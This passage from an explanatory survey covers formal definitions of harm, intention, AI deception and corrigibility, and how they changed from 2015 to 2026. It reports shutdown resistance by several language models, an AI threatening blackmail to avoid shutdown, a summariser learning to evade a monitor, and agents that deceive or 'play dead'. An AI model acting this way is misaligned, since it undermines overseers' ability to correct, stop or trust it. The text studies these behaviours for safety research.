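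Suppose Veronica pulls Betty out of a fast river but breaks Betty's arm. If the only alternative was to let her drown, the rescue is not a harm under either definition. If Veronica could have saved her without breaking the arm, the answer depends on the default. Under the default-utility definition, the rescue is a harm if the default is the utility of being unhurt, but not if it is the utility of drowning. Under the default-action definition, it is a harm if the default is a careful rescue, but not if it is no rescue.

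A self-driving car example from Beckers and colleagues has the same structure. The car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car. This injures the driver, Bob, but less severely than hitting the stationary car would have. If the default is that Bob is uninjured and the car could only hit the fence or carry on, the system harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, because the alternative was worse. Bob replies that the system could have alerted him and that he would have swerved around the obstacle. If he is right and the model includes this third option, the system strictly harmed him. The default-action formula similarly gives zero if the default is to carry on and a positive number if the default is to alert Bob.

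### The dispute between the two definitions

Richens and colleagues consider the default-utility definition "too permissive", meaning that it counts too many actions as harmful. Suppose a soldier is drowning while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will fire if he doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. Nothing the officer could have done would have saved him. But the first sharpshooter did not fire, and if we hold that fact fixed, a rescue would have succeeded. The officer's decision therefore counts as harm. It even counts as strict harm, since a rescue attempt would not have left the soldier worse off. If we lowered the default utility to avoid this result, the second sharpshooter's shot would no longer count as harm either.

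In a second counterexample, which concerns H1, a thief takes money from Bob and a sympathetic colleague gives him the same amount. If the default is what Bob had at the start, he ends up no worse than the default, so under H1 the theft did not harm him. The default would have to rise with the sum stolen for the theft to count as harm.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, criticise the default-action approach in turn. They measure harm as the largest value of min(d, u(o′)) − u(o) across the alternative outcomes o′, or zero if that value is negative, where d is the default utility and u(o) is the utility of the actual outcome. They then rescore the two treatments, setting d to the utility of recovery and using each treatment as the alternative to the other. Of the 20% who die under treatment 1, four in five would have survived under treatment 2, so treatment 1 harms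 16% of patients. Treatment 2 harms all of the 20% it kills, because it causes their deaths even when the disease would have killed them anyway.

They consider no treatment a poor default because, under that default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. If treatment 2 were the only one available, a doctor who wanted to minimise harm would withhold it, although it raises the recovery rate from 50% to 80%. The objection is weaker against an agent that weighs harm against utility. In this example, an agent maximising U − λh would give the treatment if λ is below 3. But the aripiprazole study used values of λ up to 100, so the problem could arise in practice.

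Beckers and colleagues had also argued that an agent that takes the default action can never do harm. For example, if the default is to follow clinical guidelines, a doctor who follows them has not harmed a patient who then has a rare, severe allergic reaction to the treatment. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a baseline for comparison, not a standard of good conduct. To learn whether the drug itself was harmful, one should compare giving it with giving no drug.

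Both definitions therefore get many cases right only after somebody has chosen a suitable default, and that choice can reverse a decision. In another example from *Quantifying Harm*, a medicine keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5, while surgery either restores full health, with a utility of 1, or kills the patient. Suppose the risk of death is 10%. If the default is full health, the medicine causes more expected harm than surgery, because surgery would usually have cured the patient. If the default is 0.5, because the patient has got used to living with the medicine, the medicine causes no harm and surgery causes an expected harm of 0.05.

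Both groups see this flexibility as an advantage, since people disagree about what they are entitled to expect. A waiter can expect a tip in the United States but not in much of Europe. Lawyers can argue about the right default after an accident, but an agent that has to obey a rule against harm needs a default beforehand for every kind of situation it may meet. Neither definition supplies a general method for choosing one.

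Checking for harm can also be slow. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an event caused harm in their sense is intractable in the worst case, because a checker may have to try holding every possible set of variables fixed. They expect most practical models to be small enough to check. Richens and colleagues doubt this and point out that even their dosage model has a continuous range of doses and outcomes.

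### Intention

Misleading someone by accident is not deception, so most definitions of deception include intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as intending an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent.

Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it. This test also counts means to an end as intended. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, because it would have no reason to resist if nobody could switch it off.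 A ban on manipulating overseers, which is part of corrigibility, needs some definition of intent like this one.

Formally, an agent with policy π intends a set of outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π̂ such that

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as it is under π]

and fixing fewer of these outcomes, or fixing them in fewer circumstances, would not be enough. The second requirement keeps side effects out.

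This captures only what lawyers call direct intent. A person who blows up a plane to collect the insurance does not, in this sense, intend to kill the passengers. Legal notions of indirect intent cover such near-certain side effects, but a specification that forbade only directly intended harm would not count the passengers' deaths as a violation.

Because observers usually don't know an AI system's utilities, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the definition, which tests whether the system's behaviour changes when the outcome is fixed in its environment. They prove that the two versions agree if the system acts optimally under every such change to its environment and switches policy only for a strictly higher utility.

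### Deception in a war game

Structural causal games extend causal models to several agents. Besides ordinary variables, they contain decisions, which the agents make, and utilities, which the agents try to maximise. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues used them in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) to define deception. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. A signaller S deceives a target T about a statement φ if

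1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

Belief, like intention, is defined by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as it would after observing that φ is true, and would have acted differently after observing that φ is false.

In their war game, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. Only S knows which. S either defends its position or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack. T gets 1 point for attacking a weak opponent or sparing a strong one. S gets 2 points if T does not attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

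In equilibrium, S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S gets 2 points by defending, since T then leaves it alone, but only 1 by retreating. T does well to leave a defender alone because nine in ten are strong. Now suppose that S is weak, and let φ be "S is strong":

- *Intention.* S's policy is worth 2.9 points on average: 3 when it is strong and 2 when it is weak. The honest policy of retreating when weak is worth only 2.8, because T attacks a retreating S. But if T were certain not to attack, honesty would be worth 3. S thus intends to prevent the attack.
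- *False belief.* T does not attack, which is what it would do if it had observed that S was strong. If it had observed that S was weak, it would have attacked. So T believes that S is strong, and this is false.
- *No belief on S's part.* S defends whatever its type, so its behaviour does not depend on φ, and by the behavioural definition it does not believe φ.

All three conditions hold, so S deceives T, but the last one holds for an odd reason. S can see that it is weak, yet by the same test for belief it doesn't believe it is weak either, because it would have acted the same way if it were strong. The definition correctly classifies this case as deception, but it doesn't account for what S knows.

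Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to train agents that do not deceive. Their program checks a policy in every possible setting of the game and rejects it if all three conditions hold in any of them. They compared it with an older method that removes S's influence on T from the game during training. In the war game, both methods produced the best honest policy, while an agent trained without either learned to deceive. In a second game, S could earn points only by influencing T's decision. S usually earned them when T guessed correctly, but could occasionally earn more by misleading T. The agent learned nothing under the older method, because it blocked honest reports as well as lies. The check again led to the best honest policy. The experiment is a proof of concept, since both games last a single round, T's policy never changes, and there are few enough settings to try them all.

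### Tests on a language model

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural test of intention on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. They gave it a scenario, then changed the prompt so that some outcome was already certain, and checked whether the meaning of its answer changed. They report individual exchanges but no success rates.

When a user described a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Because its answer changed once help was coming, the test counted getting the user to seek help as something GPT-4 had intended. In another scenario, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at yellow fruit. It stopped once the user said "banana" but continued if the user said "apple". When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after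 "monkey", GPT-4 tried to get the user to say "monkey" first, so the test also identified an intermediate goal.

The test gave a wrong result in another case, in which GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the added sentence revealed what the text was about, or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. The paper discusses both possibilities and concludes that the test requires the observer's causal model to match the system's. Telling a language model that the outcome is already guaranteed also gives it new information, which may change its goals.

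### Do behavioural tests of belief fit current models?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, examine this problem more broadly. They accept inferring beliefs from behaviour, and hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict what it does. But they argue that this inference is much harder for language models than for animals.

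Animals have fairly predictable goals, so an observer can infer what an animal believes from what it does. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and many combinations of them fit the same behaviour. An animal or a person may also reveal a lie by acting inconsistently with it, but a chatbot's only actions are its statements. If a chatbot asserts something in one conversation and denies it in another, it is unclear which statement, if either, reflects what it believes.

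Prompts add to the difficulty because they can change what a model believes or lead it to play a role. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as an agent guarding classified documents and has the President ask about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave false assurances, but it also described its own ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if it were writing fiction. When asked who had probably written such prompts, it very often named AI safety researchers or machine learning engineers. It almost always identified itself as Gemini again when asked to stop role-playing.

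The same model behaved differently when a prompt told it that it was Qwen, a Chinese model. It was very hard to persuade it otherwise, and the researchers think the prompt may have changed its belief about itself. "I am Qwen" would then be an honest mistake, whereas the assurances to the President would be role-play. The definition of deception in causal games has no separate category for role-play. Under that definition, the target would have to be either the President, treated as a real person with beliefs, or the researcher who wrote the prompt, who was not deceived.

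A model may behave misleadingly without having any beliefs about its target. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications under a reward biased against certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe applicants of those nationalities more critically instead. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may only have acquired a habit that training rewarded. To find out which, researchers would have to vary what the model believes about the monitor and see whether its summaries change. This again requires prompts that change one belief and nothing else.

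The clearest evidence comes from models that state a plan to deceive in their written reasoning. Smith and colleagues accept such statements as good labels for current models, but a detector validated only on stated plans may miss unstated ones. They see more promise in agents that use tools, whose actions can contradict their words.

Other researchers define deception without referring to intention. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) adopts a functional definition like those biologists use for animals, because it is unsettled whether attributing intentions to language models is useful. *AI Deception* (2025) defines a signal as deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs that lead the receiver to act in the signaller's favour.

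Such definitions require assumptions about the listener's mind instead of the speaker's. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) models a listener who updates a prior belief by Bayes' rule, based on what they expect the speaker to say in each possible situation. In the war game, a target who expected honesty would become certain that S was strong on seeing S defend, while a target who knew that S always defends would learn nothing and stay at 90%. S does the same thing in both cases, but a measure based on how far beliefs shift would count only the first as deception.

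A monitor could apply the functional approach without determining what the model intends, which is an advantage in a specification. The approach also covers harmful behaviour that may involve no plan, such as flattery. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that broad behavioural definitions are useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model misled somebody. A model may repeat a popular misconception because its training data made the false sentence likely, or it may choose a false sentence because of its effect on the reader. Better data might fix the first model, but the second could still mislead people about things it has learned correctly.

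## How has the definition of an AI that accepts shutdown changed since 2015?

*Corrigibility* is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating its overseers. Researchers have been trying to define it precisely since 2015 and have revised the definition several times, usually because someone found an agent that met the existing definition but still behaved badly.

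### The criteria of 2015

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the notion with four informal criteria. A corrigible system

- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault;
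- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

An agent that maximises almost any utility function has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can usually achieve more by continuing to run. Penalising deception would not remove that reason. The agent would still gain by misleading its programmers, so it would search for ways to mislead them that the formal definition of deception did not cover.

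To study the problem mathematically, Soares and colleagues reduced it to three steps: the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. One utility function, U_N, describes the agent's normal task, and another, U_S, rewards shutting down. The aim is to combine them so that the agent (1) shuts down if somebody presses the button, (2) has no incentive to prevent the press, (3) has no incentive to cause it, (4) builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands, and (5) otherwise maximises U_N.

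The obvious way to combine the two utility functions, using U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does, can give the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose the task is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 4. The agent then gains 6 by keeping the programmers away from the button. If shutting down is worth 15 instead, the agent gains 5 by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. The agent has neither incentive only if the two values are equal, and they have to stay equal as its prospects change.

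Utility indifference is a method of keeping them equal. The idea comes from Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, which imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. An ordinary AI would have a reason to seize the detonator, but an indifferent one would not. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, an agent whose first action was *a* receives U_S plus a correction if somebody presses the button:

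f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

The first term adds the value of the work the agent will miss, and the second subtracts what it expects to get from U_S. The agent's expected total is then the same whether or not anyone presses the button.

### How an indifferent agent lets its off switch decay

Suppose the agent is starting a construction project and has to write the software for the heavy machinery. It could make the machinery halt on a shutdown command, at a small cost in time. If somebody presses the button and the machinery keeps running, U_S is very low. With invented numbers, the agent's options look like this:

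| | U_N if not pressed | U_S if pressed | Correction f | Total if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software with a stop function | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Software without one | 100 | −1000 | 1100 | 100 |

The agent leaves out the stop function because the correction fully offsets the loss of 1000. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent will not sacrifice even the slightest task performance to preserve its shutdown behaviour, however bad the result would be after a press. This violates the fourth requirement. They attribute the failure to a conflict with the fifth, because an agent that behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser until the press has no reason to sacrifice anything to prepare for it.

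A second failure involves a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But the agent could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected U_N given no press is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm and causes its own shutdown, which the third requirement was meant to rule out. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was wide open.

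### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a robot that tries to maximise the human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. The robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose a robot believes an action is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting immediately is worth 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the human to decide, and she is rational and knows the action's true value, she will permit it only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. Waiting is worth more because the robot learns from her choice whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human the robot never loses by waiting,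 and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The result depends on how reliable the human's judgement is compared with the robot's. If she makes the right choice with probability q, whatever the stakes, waiting is better than acting in this example only when q is above 54%. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, q must be above 98%. The paper's own example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

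Designers could strengthen the robot's incentive to accept shutdown by making it less sure what the human wants, but an under-confident robot is less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the human is the robot's only source of information in their model. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, get the information elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

Carey (2017), *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when programmers make a mistake in the robot's model of what people might want. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory behind the off-switch game. In Carey's games, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. One time in ten, a sign error makes the robot value the −50 outcome at 54. The robot then takes the risky action whatever the human says, even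 if ordered to shut down, because no order can correct an error in the function it uses to interpret orders. The human loses 50 this way in 5% of games, or 2.5 per game on average. The other games can't make up for that loss, so no strategy gives the human a positive expected result.

Hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown order fixes the problem in this game and gives the human an expected reward of 0.9. But the faulty version of the robot will take a route on which the shutdown button does not work if one is available. Carey notes that a wrong prior, meaning wrong initial beliefs about what people want, would cause the same problem as the sign error.

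Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give a case where only the agent's prior is wrong. The agent can distort its operator's answers to a three-way question and then decode them. The distortion might work in either of two ways, and if the agent's prior favours the wrong one, it decodes the answers incorrectly and the operator's expected utility is −2/3. Shutting down would have given 0. Leaving the operator alone and following the answer would have given 2/3 in either case.

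The off-switch game made an agent's acceptance of shutdown depend on whether its beliefs were correct, but a shutdown button is needed mainly when something in the agent is wrong.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt responded by defining acceptance of shutdown in terms of the agent's behaviour and its consequences. Their main example is a highly capable chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot first shapes the conversation, and the user then either asks it to stop (H = 0) or lets it continue (H = 1). Finally, the chatbot either shuts down properly (S = 0) or does not, for instance by opening a new window and carrying on. U is the user's utility, with 0 as a neutral level.

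A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience:* P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1
- *Vigilance:* with probability 1, if E[U | what the user knows] < E[U_{S=0} | what the user knows], then H = 0
- *Caution:* E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

U_{S=0} is the utility the user would have if the system shut down. In the obedience condition, do(H = 0) is an intervention that sets the request to "shut down" whatever the user would actually have said, so the condition also applies when the user would not have asked. If it covered only real requests, a chatbot could satisfy it vacuously by talking every user out of asking, just as an agent can satisfy the stop rule by cutting the operators' channel.

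The vigilance condition requires users to ask for shutdown whenever, given the information they have, stopping would be better for them in expectation than going on. They may also ask at other times. The expectation is calculated using the agent's actual policy, so a user who fails to ask because the chatbot has lied about its plans is not vigilant, and the chatbot's policy fails the test.

These two conditions still allow an agent to make itself indispensable, so that even a well-informed person would not want to switch it off. Suppose a system takes over a hospital's records and dismantles the old ones. Keeping it running leaves the hospital with a utility of −50, and shutting it down would leave it with −100. A vigilant hospital does not ask for shutdown, and the system would obey if it did, but the hospital is worse off than if it had never installed the system. Caution rules this out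 by requiring that shutdown leave people at or above the neutral level in expectation.

Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable policy is *beneficial*, meaning that E[U] ≥ 0. The proof divides the situations in which the user might be deciding into two groups:

1. In some situations, shutdown is better for the user. Vigilance ensures that the user asks for it, and obedience ensures that it happens. Expected utility there is exactly what shutdown gives.
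2. In all other situations, the agent's actual behaviour is at least as good as shutdown, because otherwise they would belong to the first group.
3. Averaging over both groups gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}], and caution says that the right-hand side is at least 0.

Suppose a conversation with the chatbot is worth 1 to half of its users and −1 to the other half. If the chatbot doesn't influence their judgement and obeys them, the first half continue and the second half stop, so the average value is 1/2.

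A different chatbot could manipulate its users, work out what they really want, and do the opposite of what they say whenever they are mistaken. Carey and Everitt call this policy *shutdown aligned* because it shuts down in exactly the right cases. Shutdown alignment and caution together also guarantee benefit. But if a user's values changed so that she only wanted the chatbot to obey her, she would get −1 from it, compared with 0 from shutdown. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to protection against such changes, as long as the changes do not make the user less vigilant. This is their argument for requiring probability 1 in both conditions.

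Earlier methods did not guarantee all three conditions. Under causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, the agent plans for both a world in which somebody sets the request to "shut down" and one in which somebody sets it to "continue", ignoring its own influence on which occurs. In the construction example, software with the stop function now scores 99 + 0 and software without it scores 100 − 1000, so the agent keeps the stop function. But causal indifference gives the agent no reason to inform the user properly, so vigilance can still fail.

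### What the 2023 definition still permits

Shutdown instructability allows some manipulation. An agent may influence people's moods, preferences, or instructions about matters other than shutdown, as long as it does enough good that a vigilant person would still let it run. Carey and Everitt's example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. The agent might even manipulate people into being vigilant. The second criterion of 2015 prohibited attempts to manipulate, which would require defining intention. Carey and Everitt chose a condition on behaviour because people can test it without access to the agent's internals.

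The definition is also hard to apply. Vigilance and caution both refer to the user's true utility function, and designers who knew that function could build an agent to maximise it, so they would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt present an algorithm that maximises reward subject to the three conditions, but acknowledge that it needs workable approximations of these concepts.

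The predicate S is no simpler. Cutting the power clearly shuts down a program on one computer, but it could be dangerous for a system that runs an electricity network and useless against one that has delegated its work to other agents. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, describe an agent that "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. They prove that if nearly optimal agents shut down promptly in one environment, nearly optimal agents also do so in sufficiently similar environments, provided they do not play dead. If they do, the guarantee can fail after an arbitrarily small change to the environment.

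### Thornley's theorem

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley returned the focus to the agent's preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates his three conditions: the agent shuts down when somebody presses the shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last condition matters because an agent that does nothing would satisfy the other two.

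Thornley considers an agent that can make a press less likely, leave the button alone, or make a press more likely. The theorem makes six assumptions about it:

- Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two outcomes.
- It does not mind shifts of probability between outcomes that it ranks equally.
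- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
- It does not care in itself whether it has interfered with the button.

If such an agent even slightly prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably act to prevent the press, and if it even slightly prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed, it will reliably cause the press. Agents that satisfy familiar principles of rational choice and care about what happens after the press will therefore usually violate the second condition.

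Thornley proposes removing the agent's preference between shorter and longer runs. A *POST-agent* (short for "preferences only between same-length trajectories") still prefers a productive hour to a wasted one, but it has no preference between running for an hour and running for a day, so it has no reason to delay its shutdown. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds to choose randomly among the available run lengths and to collect as many coins as possible within each. The agents came close to the best possible scores on both.

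### Nayebi's ordered values

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, kept the agent's preference for doing its task but placed other values above it. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, in this order:

1. *Deference:* +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. *Switch access:* a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
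3. *Truthfulness:* +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact:* a penalty for changing the prospects of a range of other goals, as irreversible actions do.
5. *The task itself.*

The weights have to be far enough apart. Suppose they are 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, and the task utility lies between −1 and 1. An agent that acts without approval loses 20 on deference and can gain at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 on truthfulness, low impact and the task. It gains nothing on preserving the switch, because waiting already leaves the switch intact, so no task reward within that range can make acting without approval worthwhile. Nayebi proves that in a one-decision game the best policy meets all the 2015 requirements except the one about building other agents, which does not arise there. Small errors in learning the five utilities produce only a small probability of failure.

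Another theorem covers many steps and agents that create other agents with the same five values. It applies only if every safety margin is larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest reward possible in one step and γ is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. One of the margins is smaller than the fourth weight, while M is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. This excludes agents that plan long projects, which need a γ close to 1.

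Unlike Carey and Everitt, Nayebi does not need the human's utility function to obtain obedience. But Nayebi proves that an agent can be obedient or beneficial without being both. To guarantee benefit, Nayebi also assumes vigilance and caution. The truthfulness term does not ensure vigilance, because an agent can mislead its overseers by choosing which true statements to make. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate these conditions.

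*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets a similar priority by requiring that an agent told to shut down always have an option it prefers to blocking the shutdown. Utilities are non-Archimedean when no amount of a lower good can outweigh a higher one.

### When should an agent shut down, and at what cost?

Obeying a shutdown request is not always desirable, as the example of the toddler in the self-driving car shows. Thorstad therefore makes the definition relative to circumstances. In circumstances C, the agent shuts down on request and does not try to prevent the request. Otherwise, it pursues its goals competently. Thorstad also drops the ban on causing shutdown, since an agent about to do great damage arguably should encourage people to stop it.

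For arguments about existential risk, Thorstad takes C to be the situations in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and argues that Thornley's theorem shows little about them. A request to stop is evidence that something is badly wrong, and an agent that learns from it may come to prefer shutdown. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also violate the sixth assumption, because it would not be indifferent between obeying a request and defying it.

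This reply assumes that the agent's beliefs and values are roughly right, and neither was in Carey's faulty robot. Thorstad answers that an agent that doesn't always do what people want is still far from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That is plausible if the agent's values are only mildly imperfect. A sign error is a different kind of fault, though Carey's games don't show how often one would occur.

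Making the definition relative to circumstances C has a drawback, because somebody has to specify C in advance. If the agent judges whether those circumstances apply, faulty beliefs can lead it to conclude that they do not.

Thorstad also objects that POST-agents can perform worse than ordinary agents. In one grid world, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. Suppose the agent can collect one coin in the shorter run and 100 in the longer run. An ordinary agent always presses the button and collects 100, while a POST-agent picks a length at random and averages 50.5. Both count as fully "useful" by the measure that Cullen and colleagues train for, because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this difference in performance. The POST-agent's loss grows without limit as the longer run becomes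 more valuable, although it matters less where the operators decide how long the agent runs.

Nayebi's design has its own drawbacks. The agent waits for approval before every action, so someone has to supervise each step, and it would also defer to a toddler.

### Do shutdown experiments measure the same thing?

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) tested thirteen language models in more than 100,000 trials. The models solved simple maths problems and ran a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, they learned that the next use of the command would start a script to shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still managed to solve more problems.

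According to Thorstad's summary, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, 2025 models that have since been superseded, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction to allow it. Such an instruction reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the instruction added that models should comply even if the task was unfinished. The strictest wording, which Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* gives in full, said that complying "should take priority over literally any other instruction", and Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of trials. Schlatter and colleagues were also surprised to find that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing rules.

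In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same environment and concluded that it resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. The resistance vanished once the prompt clearly gave shutdown priority. Thorstad reports that resistance also fell to zero in three leading models when the prompt explained that they could comply by continuing to call the command for the next problem. The same happened when the prompt gave a reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them.

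In Carey and Everitt's terms, the resistance rates of 88% to 95% are weak evidence about obedience. The models were given a task and a notice but were not asked to allow the shutdown, so it is doubtful that H was 0. The later conditions did include that request, so Grok 4's rates of 72% and 67% are evidence of disobedience unless the model misunderstood which instruction took precedence, which the reanalysis makes a serious possibility. Even a 2% rate would violate the formal condition, which requires probability 1. No number of trials can confirm that condition, since a model that never resists in 1,000 trials could still have a true resistance rate of about 0.3%.

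Attributing the resistance to an unfinished task is not entirely reassuring. Soares and colleagues predicted in 2015 that an agent would resist shutdown because it would stop the agent from achieving its goal, even if the agent had no separate wish to survive. However, the reanalysis showed that a clear instruction was enough to override that incentive in this environment.

The maths test did not examine vigilance, because it involved no human decision that the model could influence. An earlier experiment that Thorstad describes comes closer. Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The vigilance condition is meant to exclude such threats. Thorstad objects that the maths test was a single task in which no model could do significant harm. *ShutdownMod* (2026)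 offers a way to test a wider range of tasks by turning any recorded run of an agent into a shutdown test.

### The versions and their counterexamples

| Version | Case that broke it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward plus a fixed reward for shutting down | The agent gains by preventing the press or by causing it | A correction term that makes both outcomes equally valuable |
| Utility indifference | The agent leaves out a stop function to save a trivial cost, or presses its own button after bad luck | Uncertainty about what the human wants; separately, planning for both possible requests |
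| Off-switch game (2016) | A robot with a sign error or a wrong prior ignores the human | Conditions on behaviour |
| Obedience and vigilance alone | The agent makes itself indispensable | Caution |
| Shutdown instructability (2023) | The agent manipulates people about other matters while doing enough good, and the conditions refer to a utility function nobody has | Ordered values, with truthfulness above the task (2025) |
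| Thornley's conditions (2024) | An agent with ordinary preferences prevents or causes the press | No preferences between runs of different lengths |
| No preferences between run lengths | The agent gives up any benefit of a longer run | No agreed change; Thorstad would require shutdown only in specified circumstances |
| Ordered values (2025) | The agent misleads with true statements, or defers to a toddler | None so far |

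## What makes a formal definition adequate?

Counterexamples led to most of the changes in how researchers define corrigibility. But a definition with no known counterexample may still have an undiscovered one, so researchers have to judge it on other grounds too. Philosophers worked on what those grounds should be long before anyone needed definitions for AI systems.

### Carnap's four criteria

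Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle of scientifically minded philosophers, used the word *explication* for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, divides the process into two steps. The author first clarifies the old concept informally, with examples of what it covers and what it doesn't, and then introduces the new one with explicit rules for its use. Carnap's 1950 book *Logical Foundations of Probability*, which Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015) discuss in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, sets four criteria for the new concept:

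- *Similarity:* it can replace the old concept in most cases where people have used the old one.
- *Exactness:* its rules of use are precise enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
- *Fruitfulness:* it allows people to state many general laws or theorems.
- *Simplicity:* it is as simple as the other criteria allow.

In one of Carnap's examples, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of a fish with a narrower one, roughly "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", which excludes whales. The new concept gives up some similarity to the old one but is more fruitful, because more general statements are true of the animals it covers. All four of Carnap's criteria are matters of degree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, stresses that an explication can only be better or worse for a purpose, and that none is the single correct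 one.

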